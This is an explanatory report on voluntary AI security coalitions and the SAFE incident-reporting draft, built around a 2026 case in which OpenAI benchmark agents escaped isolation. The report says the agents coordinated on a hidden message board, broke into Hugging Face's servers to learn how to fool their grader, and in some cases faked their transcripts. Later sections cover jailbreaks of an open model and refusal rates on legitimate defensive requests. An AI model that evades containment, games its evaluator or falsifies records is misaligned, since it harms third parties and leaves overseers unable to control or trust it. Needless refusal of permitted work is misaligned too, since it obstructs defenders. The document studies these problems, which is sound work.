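# Industry-led AI security coalitions formed after high-profile incidents: what they promise, who joins them and whether they change behaviour

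## The July 2026 break-in and the coalitions around it

An AI security coalition is a voluntary body in which several companies, many of them competitors, pursue a shared security aim. Members work together to write guidance, build tools, share threat information, or repair software they all depend on. Six such coalitions started between July 2023 and August 2026, four of them in the last five months of that period. One of the four is the Open Secure AI Alliance (the Alliance), which the chipmaker Nvidia launched with three dozen partners on 27 July 2026. Eleven days earlier, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had disclosed that an AI system had broken into its servers. The system turned out to belong to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

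A regulator acts under a law, so it can demand documents, order changes and punish companies that never agreed to its authority. These coalitions are voluntary, so they can bind only the companies that join, and only to what those companies accepted on joining. Akrites, a coalition that repairs open-source software, requires each member to lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* contrasts the Alliance, whose members hope to define safe use of AI from within the industry, with the European Union, which already influences how developers release their models.

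### The break-in

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. It can run a program, read the output, choose the next action and continue like this for hours or days. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and limits. The harness matters as much as the model for security, because a model that may be able to edit only a single file in a restrictive harness can reach other computers in a permissive one.

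On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to see the upper limit of their ability, so it ran them without the full safeguards of its public products. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and no contact with one another, but both restrictions failed.

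This was not the first time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had been leaving messages for each other on an internal system since 12 May, and one had reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. When the same system had an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not realise that the agents had built a message board there. They had the system rebuilt, which wiped the board, but agents set up a new one soon after the evaluations resumed.

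By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over that weekend they spread through several of the company's internal systems. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and shut the agents out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the public models on its platform. Staff could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose system it was.

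OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after its agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators connected the alarm to the break-in, and on 21 July the company disclosed its part. It later called the episode a "warning shot".

The fullest outside account comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI let three of their researchers work on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research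 model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents then active on the board joined in quickly, although their written reasoning showed they recognised it was outside their task.

The explanation of the agents' motive changed between July and August. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its disclosure of 21 July that the models had been looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers by other means. They believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's August account fits this conclusion. Its models had never solved 198 of the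 benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents gained nothing from the effort, because the version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not check how answers were produced.

The correction matters in practice because hundreds of agents working together to mislead their grader are a problem with how the models behave. A company can secure an answer key, but better security addresses only part of that problem.

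The counts are more reliable than the findings about motive. They rest on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, which the investigators checked against each other. But the material was so large that Wijk and colleagues gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they warned that its summaries may have been too charitable. OpenAI agreed the scope with them in advance and could redact non-public information, though they reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. The scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

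The July break-in was one of several similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A review of the company's test records had found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by another Claude model on the live internet during the institute's own testing.

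### Six coalitions and their occasions

Some of the coalitions take a side in a dispute about how developers should release their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed.

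In order of their launch, the six are:

- 26 July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it to support safety research, identify good practice and share information with governments, as they set out in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023).
- 18 July 2024, the Coalition for Secure AI. OASIS Open (2024), a standards organisation, hosts this project, which Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal lead as its main founding sponsors; it produces guidance and tools for building AI systems securely.
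- 7 April 2026, Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave eleven partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).
- 25 June 2026, Akrites. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, started it with about twenty founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to coordinate the repair of flaws in widely used open-source code.
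- 27 July 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia founded it to develop open models, harnesses and security tools for defenders, and on 2 September it moved under the Linux Foundation's governance, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports.
- 27 August 2026, an open letter on cyber defence. More than 100 companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, called for a worldwide effort to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks, according to Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*.

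The founders of the first four bodies on this list pointed to general trends and named no incident, so most of the bodies listed do not appear to have been formed in reaction to disasters.

The Frontier Model Forum was founded while governments were debating how to regulate AI, and Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. The sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI complained of fragmented, inconsistent guidelines. They are very unlikely to have been reacting to a sudden shock, since Google (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that preparation had taken a year.

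Glasswing and Akrites responded to a more specific trend, which was that AI models were finding software flaws faster. Anthropic formed Glasswing because of what it had seen its own model do. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations. Glasswing is the least like an association of equals, because Anthropic owns the model and decides who may use it. In October, Anthropic began moving the members into an access programme for security professionals. Akrites dealt with the effect of the same trend on volunteers who maintain open-source code, who were receiving more reports of flaws than they could handle.

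Only the Alliance closely fits the pattern of a coalition forming after an incident. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cited the Hugging Face break-in as "a clear reminder" that defenders need open systems. Hugging Face had turned to an open-weight model for its forensic work after closed models refused to help, and NVIDIA drew its lesson from that rather than from OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents. Hugging Face joined the Alliance. The Stack reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined as of early September.

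Even here the incident is only part of the explanation. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) reports that the foundation, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed an open letter the week before the launch, urging policymakers to encourage open-weight models instead of restricting them. Nvidia's launch statement contains a similar appeal to regulators. The break-in therefore gave the founders a vivid example for a position that several of them were already defending in public. Nobody outside the companies can say whether they would have formed the Alliance that summer without it.

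The August letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is a borderline case. It came out one day after OpenAI and the METR team published their reports, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presented it against the background of the summer's breaches. But the letter mentions none of those breaches. It discusses future attacks and makes requests of all organisations, and of security companies, governments and AI developers in particular. It also does not create a body in the ordinary sense, and it imposes no binding duties on the companies that sign it.

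OpenAI already belonged to three of these coalitions when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, sponsored the Coalition for Secure AI from the start and joined Akrites as a founding member two weeks earlier. These memberships did not prevent the break-in, but that is weak evidence against the coalitions. Akrites exists to repair open-source code, and the Coalition for Secure AI had concentrated on attacks against AI systems and on people's abuse of them. The Forum's aim of safe development at the companies building the most capable models was the most relevant to this failure, and the Forum may have prevented others that never became public.

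### When a coalition counts as changing behaviour

In this report, a coalition changes behaviour if its members do something they would not otherwise have done and security improves as a result. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, which does not require security to improve.

Judging whether a coalition meets the condition on conduct requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. On 21 July, in response to the break-in, OpenAI announced that it was tightening controls on its research infrastructure and accepting somewhat slower research as a result. The Alliance should not be credited with this change, even though it formed the same summer, because it did not exist until six days after the announcement and OpenAI did not join it. The same caution applies when a company brings a coalition a tool it was going to release anyway, or lends an engineer who would have fixed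 the same flaws in her regular job.

A coalition can also change its members' behaviour without improving security. Suppose Akrites gets engineers from rival firms to write a patch that none of them would have written alone. Attackers can still get in if the hospitals and banks that run the faulty software never install it. Pat Opet, head of information security at JPMorganChase, a bank that helped found Akrites, made this point at its launch when he said success should mean "patch deployment, not patch publication".

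## What the founding documents promise

A company that joins the Open Secure AI Alliance takes on no duties. The launch statement consists of offers of software, claims about security and requests to governments. Eight days after the launch, a group of members published a draft, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), that would require companies to report incidents like the July break-in to a common body by fixed deadlines. In early September, the draft was still open for comment and OpenAI was not a member of the Alliance.

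### The launch statement

The founding document is NVIDIA's blog post of 27 July, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security*. NVIDIA has since updated the post's list of partners, which grew from 37 organisations to more than 120, but neither version sets out any duties.

Much of the post describes software that members are sharing. Nvidia offers open models, their weights, data and NOOA, a framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. The computer maker HPE contributes to a standard for checking agents' identities cryptographically, so that only authorised ones can reach a company's systems. Hugging Face provides Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights and cannot carry hidden programs. IBM and Red Hat provide digitally signed patches. Microsoft shares a system in which several AI agents look for exploitable bugs and debate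 whether they are real, and SpaceXAI shares a coding agent.

Most of these projects existed before the Alliance did, as the technology company noze pointed out in *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), so grouping them under a new name is little evidence of changed behaviour. Only two of the commitments concern future work. SpaceXAI plans to release the weights of its Grok models, and the Alliance as a whole "will work to remediate and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies". The work on vulnerabilities is the members' only joint commitment, and the Alliance gives no numerical target, date or responsible company for it.

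Most of the security claims support the argument that defenders need open models, but one applies directly to the July break-in. Nvidia wrote that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including permissions, guardrails and logs, and not just on whether the weights are open. The break-in is good evidence for this, because OpenAI's agents got out through failures of isolation. But the founders treat the break-in only as a reason to share tools. None of them promises to check its own test environments, which would have been the most direct response to a company losing control of agents during a test.

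The requests to governments are more specific than the members' own commitments. Nvidia wants policymakers to treat open models, harnesses and security tools as defensive assets, and it warns against blanket restrictions on the most capable open systems. It also wants governments and companies to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and evaluation frameworks. Nvidia made these requests while the Trump administration was considering whether to restrict access to open-weight models, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. This was only partly true of the Alliance in July, when it opposed restrictions but had no standards to offer in their place.

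*AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, also describes what companies can do if they join without requiring any of it. Members can contribute tools, models or research, work with other foundations on shared standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers.

Two of the security specialists who spoke to Muncaster thought this was too little. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope. Gene Moody of Action1 doubted that tools could do much by themselves, because anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls. His objection applies more to attackers, who have good reason to remove the controls, than to accidents like the one in July, where the company running the agents wanted them to work.

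### Duties in the other coalitions

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also puts little pressure on its members, who are free to ignore its guidance, but it had a structure from the start. Our Today's *New Coalition for Secure AI launched* describes a governing board and a technical steering committee, with experts from universities and industry on the committee. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, companies that become sponsors get representation on these bodies, which gives them a say in the guidance. The coalition's work covers the AI software supply chain, preparing defenders, AI security governance and, in a later addition, secure designs for agents.

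Akrites demands the most of its members, who must each lend at least one engineer and pay a fee. According to noze, it runs a shared response team so that volunteer maintainers deal with one predictable partner. It also takes over critical packages that nobody maintains any longer. Lending one engineer is a modest commitment, but a member can clearly break it, whereas the Alliance's launch statement contains no promise specific enough to be clearly broken.

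The open letter of August 2026, at the other extreme, binds nobody. Some of its requests are addressed to AI developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in effect making requests of themselves.

### From Nvidia to the Linux Foundation

On launch day the Alliance lacked most of what an organisation needs to make decisions. The company noze noted that it had no detailed governance structure, joint roadmap, calendar, named leaders or first product from more than one member. This list is more credible because noze openly supports the Alliance's cause.

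The Alliance's transfer to the Linux Foundation on 2 September addressed a potential conflict of interest. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it benefits commercially from the spread of open models, and a coalition under its control would always have raised doubts about whose interests came first. Techzine reported that Nvidia stepped back so that a single vendor would not steer the Alliance. The transfer was a limited change because, as Virtualization & Cloud Review noted, the Linux Foundation had been a partner since July, when the foundation described its role as providing a neutral place for competitors to work together.

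Most of the other gaps remained. On the day of the transfer, the Open Secure AI Alliance's governance was neutral only in the sense that a neutral organisation hosted it. Its home page had an enrolment link, an outline of the parts of an agent system that need protection, and a link to the SAFE draft. The page had no information on who sat on a board, how members would settle a dispute or when they would deliver anything.

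This matters most for SAFE. Companies that are about to hand over records of their own failures will want to know who reads them.

### What SAFE would require

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which opened it for public comment on 4 August. They included the victim of the July break-in, which therefore helped write the rules for reporting future incidents. The drafters want AI developers, cloud and tool providers, companies that use AI, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to join. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

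The duties start with a list of events. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, SAFE members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system:

- gains access to another organisation's system, or exploits it, without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

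Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a member must report even if the environment seemed to be a simulation. This rule is sensible for agents because their motives are hard to establish. If OpenAI had needed to establish why its agents attacked Hugging Face before it could report the attack, it would not have reported until late August. Under SAFE, it would only need to know that its agents had entered someone else's servers.

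Members would also report certain near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so they give an industry more chances to learn. They are also much easier to keep quiet, because there is no victim to complain.

After an incident, members would have to preserve evidence, including the agent's prompts, step-by-step traces, tool use, permissions and credentials, the versions of the model and its safeguards, any human approvals, and a complete timeline. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an unsigned commentary that counts nine categories of evidence, points out that by specifying what a proper record contains, the drafters also specify which events will be invisible, namely those that leave no such record. One example is the message board that OpenAI wiped in July without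 knowing it was there. A duty to preserve evidence helps only once somebody has noticed an incident.

The next step is a structured review of everything that might have failed: the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, the monitoring, the people operating it and outside suppliers. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, reviewers would ask, for example, whether a cloud or evaluation partner had undermined a control the developer relied on.

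This breadth is one of the draft's best features, because a review of the model alone would miss the failed isolation and the late alarm in July. A SAFE review would also cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, which the METR and Redwood Research investigation left out. The review's value would depend on who carried it out and how much access they had.

Finally, SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish recommendations, in some cases as tests or detection rules that other companies can run directly. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the possible measures listed in the draft include blocking every outgoing network connection the operator has not explicitly allowed, having someone independent check the isolation, monitoring the agent's actions as they happen, and stopping the agent automatically when it is unclear what it may do.

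Cybersecurity Dive reports that companies would have 30 days to publish a preliminary report, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Almost any company could cite a legal constraint during an incident. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations development official, proposes a tighter rule. Individual reports would stay confidential, the lessons would be public, and any exception would be narrow, documented and temporary. The company involved could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

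As far as the public record shows, SAFE is still a draft. The Alliance's home page still listed it as a "Current Request for Comments" on 2 September, and no announcement of its adoption has surfaced since.

### The July break-in under SAFE's deadlines

If SAFE had been in force in July with OpenAI as a member, the time limits would have started running no later than 21 July, when the company disclosed its part. Counting from the alarm on 19 July instead would bring the fixed deadlines forward by two to four days.

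| What SAFE would require | Time limit | Due date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisation | As soon as possible | 21 July | Hugging Face had already found and disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of data | 72 hours | 24 July | Both companies had made public disclosures by 21 July |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days | 27 July | SAFE did not exist; OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office |
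| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days | 20 August | OpenAI published a first account on 21 July and a fuller one on 26 August |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 19 October | OpenAI had announced tighter controls on 21 July |

OpenAI's public disclosures came close to what SAFE would have required. The short disclosure of 21 July met the deadline for the factual report, if it counts as one. If only the fuller account counts, the report was six days late. The 90-day update would have added a statement of whether OpenAI had put its new controls in place, which an announcement of them cannot show. Otherwise SAFE would have made little difference to what the public learned after 21 July.

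Near-miss reporting could have made a larger difference in late May, when a team at OpenAI noticed some of what the agents were doing. One agent had reached the internet by then. If that had counted as a near miss, a confidential report would have been due in early June, about a month before the fatal evaluation began. Preparing it might have led someone to ask how the agent got out. This is speculative, because the draft covers only "certain" near misses and the people who noticed would have had to recognise this as one.

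Another event from May fits the draft more clearly. OpenAI agents flooded the public software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to European regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

Even a perfectly drafted SAFE would not have bound OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had joined the Alliance.

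OpenAI reported the July break-in to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. But LawAI, which researches law and AI, doubts that the EU's AI Act clearly required the report. The Act obliges developers to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. Property here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, like the unreleased one that did most of the damage in July.

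California's law is even narrower. LawAI found that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has occurred. If an agent escapes its test environment and attacks another company, the law often won't require anyone to report it.

On paper, SAFE sets a lower threshold than either law, because unauthorised access is enough. It would also send information where it is more useful, since its recommendations are meant for other AI developers with the same weakness. Californian officials may pass a report to other parts of government but not to those developers, and the public gets only an annual summary. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes between reporting an incident to a government body and exchanging knowledge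 continuously among developers, researchers and governments. SAFE combines features of both, with fixed deadlines like those for incident reporting and an audience like that of a knowledge exchange.

The Linux Foundation presents it as a way to learn rather than to assign blame or enforce rules, so a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment, and only if others found out.

### The aviation model and the missing safe harbour

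Researchers were already recommending incident reporting for AI before the Alliance existed, and they also looked to older industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites nuclear power, civil aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals as fields where such systems have been used. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks of advanced AI may become apparent only once people are using it, which limits what testing beforehand can achieve. The July break-in happened during testing, so SAFE's drafters were right to cover that stage too.

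Another design question is who may report incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises legislative proposals in the EU, Brazil and Canada for not extending their reporting provisions to members of the public who might suffer harm. SAFE's list of proposed members includes business customers and independent researchers but not the general public.

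SAFE models itself on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA runs. A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a confidential report. NASA removes the pilot's identity before the report enters its database and returns a slip as proof of filing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can fine them, waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or repeat offenders. Pilots and others have filed more than a million reports, and no reporter's identity has ever leaked, according to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*.

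In his article for CircleID, Accascina recalls using the system after he flew briefly into restricted airspace over California. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he thought he was cleared to enter. Nothing came of it, but the same confusion could have killed someone on another day. He reported it because NASA could not punish him and had no commercial stake in the outcome, and because filing gave him limited immunity.

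The Alliance's supporters describe this model a little loosely. The Linux Foundation calls ASRS a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, although it exists mainly to catch problems before they cause accidents. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's harness is like a flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. But flight recorders are used by accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain them, while ASRS relies on voluntary reports.

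Another problem with the flight recorder comparison is that AI agents can falsify their records, which an aeroplane does not do. LawAI notes that some of the agents in the July incident successfully faked their transcripts. SAFE's evidence rules will need to require records that agents cannot alter, or investigators may receive an account that is complete and well preserved but partly false.

The most serious difference is legal. SAFE has no safe harbour, meaning no promise that a report will not be used against the company that makes it. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish draws the obvious consequence: the detailed records that a company preserves for the benefit of others are also records that an injured party's lawyers can demand in court. A careful legal department might prefer to keep fewer of them. (Why a company would withhold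 a report altogether is a question for economic theory.)

The Alliance replies that security firms already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy head of security, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to take part. This is some evidence of willingness, but Soriano was promoting the scheme and spoke in its first days, before any company had to hand over anything. The precedent is also weaker than it sounds, because a security firm that shares details of a new virus is usually describing something an outsider did, and US law has specifically protected such sharing. A SAFE report would often describe what the reporting company's own agent did to somebody else, and a company risks much more by admitting that.

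The drafters could not add a safe harbour themselves, because only the state can waive its own penalties. ASRS has one because the FAA agreed to give up some fines in exchange for information. Justin Philip Flores, a commenter on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same deal after a summer in which agents had escaped. LawAI suggests a milder approach for Europe, where the AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them instead of punishing them.

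The SAFE draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and the move to the Linux Foundation helps with this. But the Linux Foundation is itself a member of the Alliance and helped to prepare the draft, whereas NASA, which holds the aviation reports, is a public agency independent of both the airlines and their regulator. Accascina argues in CircleID that SAFE should give public institutions, such as the OECD and United Nations bodies, a role in defining incidents and distributing the lessons, but no veto or access to confidential reports. He wants this settled before the pilot phase, because the first participants will set the categories that everyone else has to use. He bases this warning on the history of the body that coordinates internet addresses, which the US government initiated in 1998 and which did not gain broad international legitimacy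 until 2016.

Flores raised a problem that neither neutrality nor immunity would solve. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray into the wrong airspace whether or not the pilot reports it. Nobody outside an AI company can watch its agents that way, so a company that stays silent has a fair chance of never being caught. When Flores asked what SAFE could offer then, Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common record where none exists.

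## The argument that defenders need open models

The Alliance's central claim is that companies need open-weight models to defend themselves against attackers who use AI. In the launch statement, Nvidia supported this claim with one case, Hugging Face's own investigation of the July break-in.

### How Hugging Face used GLM 5.2

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, which would otherwise have taken days. The company says its team first tried leading commercially hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Within hours, the team had reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity.

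The disclosure did not name the commercial models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, used the company's later technical report to identify them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

The Alliance's founders give open models more credit than Hugging Face, the victim, does. NVIDIA wrote that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to "contain the intrusion", and the Linux Foundation wrote that the defenders could fix the problem only because they had open models. Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 with the analysis. Its repairs were standard ones, such as closing the flaw, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. Fast analysis helps with these repairs, but they can be done without it. Neither founder repeated Hugging Face's statement that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

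### Why a filter blocks an investigator

When someone sends a request to a hosted model, a separate program called a classifier may flag the conversation and stop it, or the model itself may refuse because its developer trained it to. Both safeguards rely mainly on the text of the conversation.

Defenders and attackers often give a model the same text. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar command in a log pastes it in and asks what it does. An attacker whose stolen tool has stopped working might do the same. The command does not show which of them has permission to work on the system, and either could claim to have it.

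*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had made to AI models while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% for the rest. It was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% for malware analysis.

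The models were more likely to refuse when a request mentioned authorisation. They refused 21.8% of these requests, and 13.7% of the same requests reworded to leave it out. A likely reason is that attackers often pretend to be security researchers, so the models have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

These figures make Hugging Face's account more believable, but they are a poor guide to how often refusals obstruct defenders today. The three models date from 2024, and developers have since changed their models and filters. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague advice as refusal, which raises the rate. The models refused none of the requests for log analysis, which is what Hugging Face was doing. Hugging Face was probably refused because its logs were full of live attack code, which made its requests look more like malware analysis.

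The only open-weight model of the three refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for the closed model that refused most often. Open weights therefore do not guarantee a helpful model, although a defender who runs one can retrain or replace it.

### The case for open weights

Besides objecting to refusals, the Alliance argues that defenders who use a closed model depend on its developer. This would be true even if the model never refused a request, and Nvidia and the Linux Foundation give three reasons to avoid such dependence.

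The most convincing reason for defenders to use open models is control of sensitive data. The logs of a break-in may contain working passwords, customers' files and details of the company's weaknesses. A company that uses a hosted model has to send all this to another firm during a crisis. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 itself, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left its systems.

Another argument for open models is that a single supplier can fail or withdraw. This had already happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stopped the company from distributing them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Officials had received reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026) reports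 that security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, protested that the move hurt defenders more than attackers. Nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. The protest also shows how much these defenders valued a closed model, which fits Nvidia's position that defenders need both open and closed models.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a smaller interruption can be just as harmful. He said a provider may flag a customer's account for handling malicious code during an active incident, but "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission".

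The founders also argue that outsiders can inspect open models, find their flaws and improve them, as they do with open-source software. This is the weakest of the three reasons. Anyone can test a downloaded model as much as they like, but its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads source code. The comparison works better for harnesses and security tools, which are ordinary software. In Hugging Face's account, the benefit came from running the model locally, not from inspecting it.

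Running a large model locally takes hardware that Hugging Face has and many victims lack. A commenter on the company's disclosure asked whether a small company could do the same with a much smaller model. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's desktop AI computers, were enough to run GLM 5.2 for this kind of work.

### What attackers gain

Attackers can download the same weights. A developer can screen requests and shut down accounts while its model is closed, but it loses both powers once it publishes the weights. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The Linux Foundation concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" for these reasons.

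In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used. Anthropic's researchers tested it and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that it can build complete, working exploits without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers add that defenders can also benefit from GLM-5.3's abilities.

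Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress these dangers, just as Nvidia has one to play them down. But TechInformed reports that British and American government agencies found a similar weakness in another Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which attempted offensive operations in their tests despite its safeguards.

Nvidia replies that keeping weights closed does not stop determined attackers from getting powerful AI. The July break-in supports this, because the attackers were a closed developer's own agents, running without its usual filters. But the break-in is evidence about how a laboratory runs its tests. It is little evidence about criminals, who cannot normally switch off OpenAI's filters and for whom a free, unfiltered model would be a real gain.

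Another reply is that the predicted harm has not appeared. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had the complete log of its break-in and still could not identify the model used until OpenAI came forward.

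The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. During that gap, defenders with access to a closed model can look for flaws before most attackers have an equally good tool. Project Glasswing depends on this head start. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Claude Mythos Preview, and Blanco reports that it built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

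The disagreement is over who gains more when both sides have the same model. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to find and fix all of them and then get every user to install the fixes. But a defender can search her own source code before releasing it and can work openly with others. Nobody has measured which side's advantage is larger with current models, and the answer is probably different for a well-staffed bank than for a small hospital.

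### Vetted access to closed models

Closed developers deal with the problem of refusals by checking who a defender is, then loosening the filters for that customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced one such scheme in February, five months before the break-in.

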